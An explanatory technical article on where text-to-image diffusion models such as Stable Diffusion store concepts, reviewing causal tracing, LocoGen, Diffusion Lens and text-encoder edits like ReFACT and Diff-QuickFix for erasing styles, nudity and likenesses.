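# Where text-to-image models store concepts, in the text encoder or in the denoising network

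## How a prompt becomes an image, and what it means for a part to store a concept

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, the *prompt*. Most such models contain two neural networks. The *text encoder* turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The *denoising network*, or *denoiser*, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors, until a picture is left. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, and the trained models can imitate particular artists, depict real people and produce nudity. *Concept erasure* is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer does one of these things. A sensible choice of which network to change depends on which one stores the concept.

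Much of the research on where text-to-image models store concepts uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022. Newer models have overtaken it, but researchers kept using it so that their results would be comparable. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give this reason for choosing it in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

### From prompt to picture

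A tokenizer first cuts a prompt such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. It puts a start marker in front and an end marker behind, then adds padding until there are 77 tokens. This prompt needs only about ten, so the rest are padding. The padding can still affect the image. *Padding Tone* (2025) explains that the encoder processes the padded prompt as a whole and that the denoiser receives the encoded padding along with the rest.

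The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the text half of CLIP, a model OpenAI built to match pictures with captions. It replaces each of 77 tokens with a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which lets a position take in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position on its own. The self-attention is *masked*, so a position can take in information only from itself and the positions to its left. The vector for "painting" is therefore the same whether the prompt ends in "Van Gogh" or "Monet", while the vectors for "Gogh", the end marker and all the padding after it can encode the artist's name. An edit that removes the name only from the vector for "Gogh" may leave it in dozens of other vectors.

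The text encoder outputs the *text embedding*, an array of 77 × 768 numbers. The denoiser that receives it is a U-Net, which shrinks an array through a series of "down" blocks and then expands it through "up" blocks. According to the project's description on Hugging Face, the U-Net has 860 million parameters, about seven times as many as the text encoder's 123 million.

Stable Diffusion's U-Net works on a small array called the *latent* instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, in which a separate autoencoder compresses pictures into latents. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, which has 48 times fewer numbers. Generation starts from a 64 × 64 × 4 array of pure noise.

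Basu and colleagues list 70 layers in the U-Net, and 16 of them are *cross-attention* layers. These are the only entrance for the text: Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, compare this model with its successors and show no second text input for it. For each location in the latent, a cross-attention layer computes a query vector. For each of the 77 text vectors it computes a key and a value, by multiplying the text vector with two learned matrices, the *key and value projections*. It then compares the query with all the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

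$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The finest level has 4,096 locations, each with its own weights over the 77 text positions. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers also has its own projections, so the same 768 numbers for "Gogh" can have a different effect in each layer.

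The U-Net uses the noisy latent, the step number and the text embedding to predict the noise. A sampling rule subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the U-Net runs again on the result, typically for about 50 steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

There is one complication. A U-Net that simply follows this recipe tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and nearly everyone corrects for this with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embedding *c* and one with the embedding of an empty prompt ∅. The sampler uses

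$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

where *z*ₜ is the current latent and *w* is the guidance scale. The bracket isolates the difference that the prompt makes, and *w* multiplies it. A scale of 1 switches guidance off; the sample code in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group behind the model, sets it to 7.5. Over 50 steps, then, the U-Net runs 100 times and the text encoder only twice. Guidance also matters for erasure, because it amplifies any faint trace of Van Gogh that an edit leaves in the prediction.

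### Training the two networks

The two networks learned different things from different data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI collected 400 million pairs of images and texts and trained CLIP on them. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, an image encoder produced one vector per picture and the text encoder produced one per caption. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion false pairings in the batch. To do well, the text encoder had to give "Van Gogh" a vector close to those of pictures that look like Van Gogh's, but it never had to produce a picture.

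Of the 77 text vectors, CLIP's training objective used only the one at the end marker. Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives all 77, so it had to learn how to use the other 76 during its own training.

T5, a language model from Google, is the main alternative to CLIP and was trained only on text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how the developers hid stretches of text, 15% of the tokens in the standard set-up, and trained the model to fill them in. The text came from a collection of about 750 gigabytes of English web pages, according to *mT5* (2020), a paper on a multilingual version. Several newer image models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, combine T5 with CLIP.

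Imagen, a Google model described in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), uses a T5 encoder, which learned from text alone. On 200 difficult prompts, human raters preferred pictures made with the largest T5 encoder to pictures made with CLIP, for both fidelity and agreement with the prompt. Text can teach an encoder that Van Gogh was Dutch and painted sunflowers, and even some words for his brushwork, but the denoiser has to store what that brushwork looks like in pixels. This argument is weaker for CLIP because, as Saharia and colleagues point out, its training on pictures may have put visual information into its text vectors.

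To train the denoiser, developers take a captioned picture, compress it to a latent, add a random amount of noise and have the U-Net predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption's embedding. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

with ε the added noise, *t* the step number, *y* the caption and τ the text encoder. Rombach and colleagues originally trained τ and the U-Net together. For Stable Diffusion, CompVis instead took the finished CLIP encoder and froze it, so that only the U-Net changed during some 1.17 million training steps. In the last 225,000 of these the developers left out the caption 10% of the time, which trained the U-Net for the empty-prompt prediction that guidance needs.

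Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the same CLIP text encoder that anyone can download separately. The encoder was frozen while the U-Net learned to use its vectors, so nothing the system learned from making pictures, including any style, is stored in the encoder.

### Three senses of "stored"

A text-to-image model needs both its text encoder and its denoising network to produce an image in Van Gogh's style, so asking where the style is stored makes little sense without defining "stored". Researchers use at least three different tests for this, often describing them with the same word.

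In one sense, *causal role*, a part stores a concept if restoring the part's activity restores the concept. Basu and colleagues test for this with *causal tracing*. They add noise to the input vectors for "Van Gogh", which removes the style from the picture. Then they copy one layer's activity from an undisturbed run into the disturbed one and check whether the style comes back.

In the *editability* sense, a part stores a concept if changing its weights, rather than its activity, removes the concept from the model's pictures. This sense is the most immediately relevant to someone who wants to erase a concept. But a successful edit may only break the connection between a name and a style, leaving the model still able to produce the style.

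A part stores a concept in the sense of *retained ability* if it can still produce the concept when given suitable input, whatever has happened to the other parts.

An experiment by Basu and colleagues shows that causal role, editability and retained ability can point to different parts of a model. Their tracing located the style in the text encoder's first self-attention layer, at the last token of the artist's name. They changed one weight matrix in that layer to remove "Van Gogh" and left the U-Net unchanged. Prompts with the artist's name stopped producing the style, and so did most paraphrases, but "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with "Van Gogh", still produced it. The style was therefore in the text encoder by causal role and largely by editability, but in the U-Net by retained ability, since the U-Net could still paint it.

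This is a single prompt, and *The Starry Night* is among the most widely copied paintings, so the U-Net may have reproduced one famous picture rather than a general style. The edited encoder also produced the vectors for that prompt, so it could still trigger the style. Tracing found causal layers inside the U-Net too. Still, Basu and colleagues conclude the same about their own method, that the concept remains in the U-Net and an optimised prompt could potentially bring it out. They add that someone with access to the weights could possibly restore the style by retraining only the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings.

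### Erasing a concept and measuring the result

Few erasure methods try to make the model produce nothing. Most redirect the unwanted concept to a harmless one, the *anchor concept*, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". In one of their edits Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the general recipe for methods that retrain the denoiser: adjust the weights until the new model's prediction for the erased concept matches the old model's prediction for the anchor. (They call the anchor the "target", a word that other authors use for the concept to be removed.)

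The usual measure of whether an erasure holds is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test prompts that still produce the erased concept according to a classifier. A lower rate is better. Kim and Qi call the same kind of ratio an "erasure success rate", but despite the name, lower is still better. What the rate shows depends on the prompts. Ordinary prompts show whether the erasure works for ordinary users. *Adversarial prompts*, which someone has optimised to get around an erasure, come closer to testing whether the model can still produce the concept. A high rate on these prompts shows that it can, but a low rate may only mean that the search for prompts was poor.

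Two further measures track how much an edit degrades the model's output. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and reference pictures; lower is better. CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for the prompt; higher is better. Researchers usually compute both on captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Some, including Basu and colleagues, also use CLIP score to compare a picture with the concept they have erased, in which case lower is better.

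FID and CLIP score are not very sensitive. When Podell and colleagues let people choose among four versions of Stable Diffusion, the base SDXL model won 37% of the votes and version 1.5 won 8%, yet neither score reflected the improvement. Scores computed on everyday captions also reveal little about how an edit affects neighbouring concepts. Kim and Qi warn that erasing Van Gogh may distort images in the styles of related painters, which would barely change an average over photographs of kitchens and buses.

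Studies of nudity repeatedly use three sets of prompts. I2P contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. Ring-A-Bell contains adversarial prompts found without access to the denoiser under attack, and MMA-Diffusion contains adversarial prompts optimised on a stand-in model. Both adversarial sets were developed using CLIP-style text embeddings, so a model with an altered text encoder might resist them only because the prompts no longer fit that encoder, even if its denoiser can still generate nudity as well as before.

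Researchers commonly score the pictures with NudeNet, an open-source detector that locates exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence value. They choose the minimum confidence for counting a picture as nude, so rates from papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

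## Tracing a concept through the model

Researchers first used causal tracing, which tests whether parts of a model have a causal role, on language models. The results suggested that the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers store factual knowledge. In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted the method to Stable Diffusion's text encoder and denoising network.

### Three runs of one caption

Tracing takes three runs of the model on the same caption. The *clean run* is an ordinary generation. In the *corrupted run* the researchers add random noise to the encoder's input vectors for the words that name the concept, and the picture loses the concept. The *restored run* starts from the same corrupted input, but the researchers overwrite the activations of one layer (the numbers it outputs) with those from the clean run. If the concept returns, they call the layer *causal*. For layer *a*ᵢ of the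 U-Net, the overwriting step is

$$\epsilon_\theta^{\text{corr}}[a_i] \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta[a_i]$$

with the layer's activations in the corrupted run on the left and those in the clean run on the right. The step for the text encoder has the same form, with τ in place of ε.

The researchers add noise at the same place in both cases. In the encoder, they restore one layer at one token position, and the unaltered U-Net then uses the resulting text embedding. In the U-Net, they restore a whole layer at every denoising step, while the cross-attention layers still receive the corrupted embedding.

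One caption in the study is "airplane in the style of van gogh". Adding noise to the vectors for "van" and "gogh" removes the style from the picture. The researchers then run the encoder on the noisy input again, but at the position of "gogh" they replace the first self-attention layer's output with the output it produced without noise. The later layers process this restored output as usual and carry its information to the end marker and padding that follow "gogh". For most captions, the picture then matches the words again. Restoring the output of a later self-attention layer instead does not have this effect.

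To score thousands of such pictures, Basu and colleagues used the CLIP score between picture and caption *c*. The effect of restoring layer *a*ᵢ is

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}}, c)\,\right|$$

where AIE stands for "average indirect effect" and *x* is a picture. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so in practice they ranked the layers by the first term alone. To set a threshold, they had people judge restored pictures for ten captions per attribute, averaged the CLIP score of each layer that worked for all ten, and took the lowest average. "Causal" is therefore a cut-off on a sliding scale. The score also covers the whole caption, so a good aeroplane earns some credit even if the brushwork is wrong.

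### One layer in the encoder, many in the U-Net

The captions covered four attributes: style (560 captions), colour (560), objects (168) and action (56). They did not cover nudity or the likenesses of real people, and later work found that erasing nudity requires changes to more than one encoder layer. Basu and colleagues give the model's version as 1.4, but as 1.5 in a later paper. Both versions have the same architecture and text encoder.

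In the text encoder, tracing found only one causal layer out of 24 for Van Gogh, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. The result was the same for all four attributes.

In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely, most densely in the up blocks, and their locations differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer recovered style but not objects, colour or action. The second down block contained a convolutional layer that was causal for objects and a feed-forward layer that was causal for colour. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network was causal for action. To the researchers' surprise, the other cross-attention layers had little effect, even though text enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

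In another experiment, Basu and colleagues restored a convolutional layer in the second down block and replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The object still came back, and they conclude that the right activations can bypass the text altogether.

This result also shows a limit of the method. At every step, the researchers copy in activations from a run in which the U-Net was already generating the object, so those activations probably contain much of a half-finished picture. The experiment shows that restoring this layer's activity can be enough for the rest of the network to produce the object, but the weights that turned the word into a shape may be in that layer or any earlier one.

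A similar doubt applies to the single causal layer in the encoder. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, and later layers work on the sum. Restoring the first self-attention layer gives all the later layers its clean output to work with. Restoring a layer halfway up is too late to keep noise from the subject's position out of the end marker and the padding. The first layer could therefore pass the test because it comes first, without holding anything specific to Van Gogh. It passed for styles, objects, colours and actions, which fits this explanation better than the idea that it stores knowledge about painters.

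### LocoGen and the models after Stable Diffusion 1

The single causal layer does not appear in some newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) extended the tracing to Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney, SDXL and DeepFloyd. They found the same causal layer in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but none in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, an open model with a T5 encoder. They conclude that a single causal layer arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. Two exceptions are weak evidence for such a rule, particularly as SDXL and DeepFloyd also differ from Stable Diffusion in their denoisers. But they do show that the 2023 result, which describes early Stable Diffusion, does not hold for text encoders in general.

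Tracing the U-Nets also gave uneven results. Causal layers were common in the Stable Diffusion models, made up only about 5% of the layers in SDXL, and were missing from DeepFloyd, where no single layer could repair the picture.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues therefore proposed another method, LocoGen, which removes the concept from the input to a few cross-attention layers. For "a house in the style of Van Gogh", most layers receive the embedding of that prompt, while *m* neighbouring layers receive the embedding of "a painting". If the picture loses the Van Gogh style, those *m* layers control that style.

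A U-Net with *M* cross-attention layers has *M* − *m* + 1 groups of *m* adjacent layers. LocoGen tries each group on a set of prompts, computes the average CLIP score between the pictures and the original prompts, and picks the group with the lowest score. For facts, such as who is president, it instead picks the group with the highest score against the updated prompt. The researchers choose the smallest *m* for which some group passes a threshold. With 16 layers and *m* = 2, LocoGen tries 15 groups instead of all 120 possible pairs, but it cannot find controlling layers that are far apart.

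| Model | Text encoder | Single causal layer in the encoder | Cross-attention layers that control style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | yes | two, from layer 8 of 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | larger CLIP | yes | two or three, from layer 8 of 16 |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | no | three to five, from layer 45 of 70 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | from layer 12 for Van Gogh, layer 16 for Monet |

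Objects and facts had their own locations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, these started at layer 6, while in SDXL the location for objects started at layer 15. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt even within one attribute, so finding it for Van Gogh did not help find it for Monet.

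Causal tracing and LocoGen give different locations for style in Stable Diffusion 1. Tracing found it in the first self-attention layer and little of it in cross-attention, while LocoGen found it in cross-attention layers around the middle of the network. The results differ partly because LocoGen only searches cross-attention. Tracing also tests whether a layer's activity is enough to bring the style back, while LocoGen tests which layers must receive the artist's name for the style to appear, so a layer can pass one test and fail the other.

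LocoGen usually did not remove a style completely. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts every rating above 1. For style, 37.5% of ratings were 4 or 5, and only 13.9% were 5, compared with 59.2% for facts. Much of an artist's style evidently also reaches the picture through layers other than the ones LocoGen edited.

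The researchers then searched the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for neurons that responded differently to prompts with and without an artist's name. They switched off the 50 or 100 neurons (of 1,280) with the largest differences. This weakened the artist's style, more so with 100 than with 50, but it also lowered the quality of the pictures, perhaps because the same neurons also affect other attributes.

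### Pictures from inside the text encoder

If the encoder's first layer supplied the whole concept, a picture made from an early layer's output should already show it. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, made such pictures. They took the vectors after encoder layer *l*, padding included, passed them through the normalisation step that usually follows the last layer, and gave the result to the denoiser:

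$$I = \text{Diff}(\text{ln}_f(h^l))$$

Here *h*ˡ is the set of vectors, ln is the normalisation, Diff is the whole denoising process and *I* is the picture. The method needs no training. Toker and colleagues applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, and asked people and GPT-4V some 66,560 questions about what the pictures showed.

In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Images generated from earlier layers often contained the right elements in the wrong arrangement, and Toker and colleagues call the early layers a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud.

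Individual concepts also took shape gradually. A kangaroo appeared by layer 8, while rarer animals such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. Pictures from earlier layers showed some animal, then one of the right broad kind. For 30 celebrities, the pictures first showed a person and only in the final layers a recognisable face. This matters for removing a likeness, because the information the denoiser needs to produce a recognisable face is not ready in this encoder until the end.

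The change across CLIP's layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 was less gradual. The first meaningful picture of an animal already resembled the final one, and later layers mainly refined it. Toker and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the encoders' training, data or architecture.

These findings are consistent with the tracing results. The first self-attention layer may provide something that all later layers need, while the later layers may still perform most of the computation that turns "Steve Jobs" into a vector that yields his face. But the findings weaken the inference from "the first layer is causal" to "the first layer holds the concept".

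When an early layer yields no face, Diffusion Lens cannot show whether the information is missing or is in a form the denoiser cannot use, because the denoiser was trained only on the encoder's final output. Earlier layers sometimes produce a correct picture when the last layer does not. This happened in about 80% of the failures on simple prompts about colours and positions. Toker and colleagues found very few such cases for celebrities and rare animals, where the earlier layers had usually failed too. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) feeds intermediate encoder states into the denoising process to recover attributes that the final embedding has lost.

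### Diffusion transformers

Most of this work concerns U-Nets, which newer models have replaced with transformers. Some newer models, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still take in the text through cross-attention. FLUX instead keeps a stream of text vectors beside the stream of image vectors, and its blocks update both, so the denoiser keeps changing the text embedding it receives from the encoder.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied all three models with a faster method than trying every group of layers. For each block, they measured how much the words that name a concept add to the image vectors. The contribution of text token *j* to image position *i* is

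$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\|\, \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}_{i,j}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_o^{h} \right\|_2$$

where *h* runs over the block's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), attn is the attention weight, *v* the token's value vector and *W*ₒ the matrix that projects the head's result back into the image stream. They averaged this over positions, prompts and random seeds and ranked the blocks. As a check, they gave the top *K* blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", and looked at whether the concept disappeared.

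How widely a concept was spread across blocks varied with the model, the kind of concept and, for styles, the artist. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks of SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, removing characters, landmarks and celebrities required changing fewer blocks than removing animals. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. Results for Van Gogh, the field's most common test case, are therefore a poor guide to the typical artist.

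Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through all 28 sets of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. Withholding the name from the best set lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, compared with 0.778 for the six top-ranked blocks. The ranking is a good approximation and takes much less computation, but the blocks where a name contributes most are not exactly those where withholding it has the largest effect.

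*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing everything block 18 of FLUX.1's denoising network adds to the image stream, across all 4,096 image patches, removes the concept under study. A few patches with extremely large values were irrelevant to the concept, so the size of activity alone is not a reliable way to locate concepts.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concerns models whose prompts come in a fixed chat template. The template's tokens carry little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder, but inside the denoiser they pick up the object's identity from the image stream and then help to maintain it. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) applies the Diffusion Lens technique to text tokens inside a transformer that also receives a reference picture, and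 finds that padding tokens absorb information from that picture. A concept can therefore end up in text positions of the denoiser that contained no trace of it in the encoder's output, and cleaning those positions in the encoder would not prevent this.

The same kind of search works on models without a denoiser, such as *visual autoregressive models*, which build a picture by predicting it at one resolution after another, from coarse to fine. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, found that concepts in these models first emerge at certain coarse resolutions and at few positions, rather than residing in a single layer. They gave a neutral prompt to the 5% of positions that responded most to the concept. On the I2P prompts, this cut nudity detections in the model Infinity-8B from 211 to 55, but raised FID from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning only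 at those positions left 75 detections and hardly changed FID.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Basu and colleagues used their tracing results to guide editing. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, edits one matrix in the text encoder. It removed concepts when applied to the first self-attention layer but failed at each of the other eleven. This seems to strongly support editing the layer that tracing identifies.

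Research on language models gives reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured the tracing effect at several layers of the language model GPT-J for each of 652 facts it had learned. They then edited each fact at each of those layers with ROME, a method that changes a single weight matrix. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

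Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect was a poor predictor of edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. When they tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

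One explanation for why tracing and editing can point to different layers is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Layers add their outputs to a shared running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. On this view, tracing shows where information is present during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the outcome, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the concept was stored in the edited layer.

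It is unclear whether this carries over to image models. In GPT-J, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, whereas Diff-QuickFix worked at only one layer of the CLIP encoder. The choice of layer therefore matters more in CLIP, although a different kind of edit might succeed at other layers. Basu and colleagues also compared averages over many concepts. In language models, averages had also suggested a link between tracing and editing, but it vanished when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. Tracing in CLIP gives the same layer for every concept, so it cannot predict which layer would be best for a particular artist.

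The evidence from denoisers is mixed. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues rewrote the key and value projections in the layers that LocoGen had identified. This worked in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL, and in some examples with objects and facts it gave better pictures than editing every layer. LocoGen also found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but the same edit there produced meaningless pictures. The researchers attribute this failure to DeepFloyd's T5 encoder. Its attention runs in both directions, so information about Van Gogh spreads to tokens before and after the name, while their edit dealt only with the name's last token.

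Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only the five top-ranked of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This erased the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, did less damage to neighbouring styles, and used about 30% less memory. However, their main comparison was with fine-tuning all the blocks, and measuring how much the choice of blocks mattered would require a comparison with five other blocks. Van Gogh's style can persist until about twelve blocks lose his name, yet changing five blocks is enough to erase styles. Both results would be expected if some layers can override others.

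The most direct challenge to localization in image models comes from research on memorised training pictures, which a model can reproduce almost exactly. Several methods try to delete such a picture by pruning the few weights that supposedly hold it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) shows that different pruning methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture, and that text embeddings from widely separated parts of the embedding space can all trigger it. These embeddings can also produce the picture through quite different activations inside the model. Fine-tuning the model against such triggers, without assuming that the picture is stored in any one place, removed it more robustly than pruning did. A single picture is a much narrower target than a style or a face, so the broader concepts are probably no easier to localize.

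## Removing a concept with small edits to the text encoder

*Text-encoder-only erasure* changes the text encoder and leaves the denoising U-Net as it was. It aims to change the text embedding for a concept such as "Van Gogh" so that the U-Net no longer produces images in his style. This takes little compute because the encoder is much smaller than the U-Net, and an edit can take seconds. Researchers disagree about which of the encoder's weights to change, but their results suggest that the choice of target output for those weights matters at least as much.

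### Rewriting a single matrix

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) introduced one of the first such edits, which was meant to update facts in a model without retraining it. To change which president the model depicts, for example, the method takes an edit prompt ("The President of the United States"), a source ("Donald Trump") and a target ("Joe Biden"). It then changes the second matrix of one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the text encoder, which contains 0.24% of the model's parameters.

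Like ROME, the language-model editor that Hase and colleagues tested, ReFACT treats this matrix *W* as a lookup table. The input is a *key* that identifies the subject, and the output is a *value* that describes it. The key *k*\* is the average input to the matrix at the subject's last word, "States", over several prompts that mention the president. The value *v*\* comes from a search:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp\big(d(E_v(s),E(x_1))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(E_v(s),E(x_j))\big)}$$

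Here *E*(*x*) is the unedited encoder's final vector at the end marker for text *x*. *E*ᵥ(*s*) is the same vector for the edit prompt *s* when *v* replaces the MLP's output at "States". The function *d* is Euclidean distance, *x*₁ is the target, and the other texts are the source and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The search thus looks for a value that brings the encoder's final output close to "Joe Biden" and keeps it far from everything else. A formula then writes the pair into the matrix:

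$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys, which limits the damage to other words.

Arad and colleagues tested 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things. The edited prompt produced the new content in 93% of pictures, and related prompts did so in 87%. Unrelated prompts were unaffected 95% of the time, and FID barely changed. After 90 edits in a row, the method worked almost as well as after one. It did worse with faces, where changing one feature could make the person look like someone else.

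These edits were meant to change what a phrase refers to without erasing the old concept. When the researchers changed "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William, they also checked that the prompt "Prince Charles" still produced Charles. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "painting" would use the same procedure, but it too would change what a phrase refers to, and the U-Net would still be able to produce Van Gogh's style.

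Diff-QuickFix, the method that Basu and colleagues built on their tracing results, does without the search. It edits the *output projection* of the first self-attention layer, the matrix that multiplies the result of the attention step before the layer passes it on. This matrix has 768 × 768 entries, or 0.06% of the model's parameters. To erase Van Gogh, they run "Van Gogh" through the layer and record the vector *k* that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name. They do the same with the anchor, "painting", and multiply the result by the original matrix *M*₀ to get the desired output *v*. The new matrix *M* should stay close to the old one while turning *k* into *v*:

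$$\min_{M}\;\lambda\,\|M-M_0\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i-Mk_i\|^2$$

The sum runs over *N* pairs of captions, and λ sets the price of departing from the original weights. The expression is quadratic in *M*, so it has an exact solution that needs no training:

$$M=\Big(\lambda M_0+\sum_{i}v_ik_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i}k_ik_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Computing the edit takes less than a second and requires no images. Basu and colleagues report that this is 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning the U-Net, with comparable CLIP scores for the erased concepts. The same sum can include several concepts, and the researchers removed 50 artists' styles this way.

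The solution also shows where side effects come from. With a single pair, the edit changes the matrix's output for any other input *x* by

$$(M-M_0)\,x=(v-M_0k)\,\frac{k^Tx}{\lambda+\|k\|^2}$$

Diff-QuickFix's edit affects a word in proportion to how much its vector overlaps with *k*, so a word whose vector is perpendicular to *k* is unaffected. ReFACT's formula has the same structure, but its *C* accounts for which vectors are common. Diff-QuickFix treats all directions alike, so it gives no extra protection to frequently used words.

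### Gradient ascent on four pictures

Both of these methods need someone to choose a replacement. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, do without one. They take four real pictures of the concept, add noise to them as in ordinary training, and adjust the encoder so that the U-Net gets worse at predicting that noise. In the notation of the usual training loss, they minimise

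$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y^*))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where *y*\* is a caption that names the concept. The minus sign turns training into *gradient ascent*, which raises the error instead of lowering it. The U-Net's weights stay fixed, although the computation still has to pass through the U-Net to reach the encoder.

Nothing in this objective protects other concepts, and the error could keep growing, so Fuchi and Takagi stop early. They go through the pictures four times for a proper noun and five times for a common noun. At two pictures per update, this comes to eight or ten updates and takes seven to eight seconds. The three U-Net methods they compared against took between ten minutes and two and a half hours. Each update is small, but it changes all 12 of the encoder's MLPs and its last self-attention layer, which together hold nearly half of the encoder's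 weights.

The model tends to replace an erased concept with a similar one. Snoopy became a dog, Grumpy Cat became an ordinary cat, and the Eiffel Tower became some other tower. The choice of pictures also affected the result. Two pictures were not enough to remove the Eiffel Tower reliably, and with four synthetic pictures it became a building instead of a tower. The procedure failed to remove "church" and "parachute". Fuchi and Takagi suspect that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's space for a small edit to move outside it.

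The researchers judged most of their results by eye, on a handful of concepts, and they distrusted CLIP scores. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, the CLIP score between the new pictures and the tower's name fell from 0.256 to 0.212. ESD, which fine-tunes the U-Net, lowered the score to 0.111, but its pictures had nothing to do with the prompt. ESD also lowered the score for Tokyo Tower from 0.283 to 0.177, while their own method lowered it only to 0.262. They argue that the right comparison would be a model retrained without the concept, which they did not have the resources to train.

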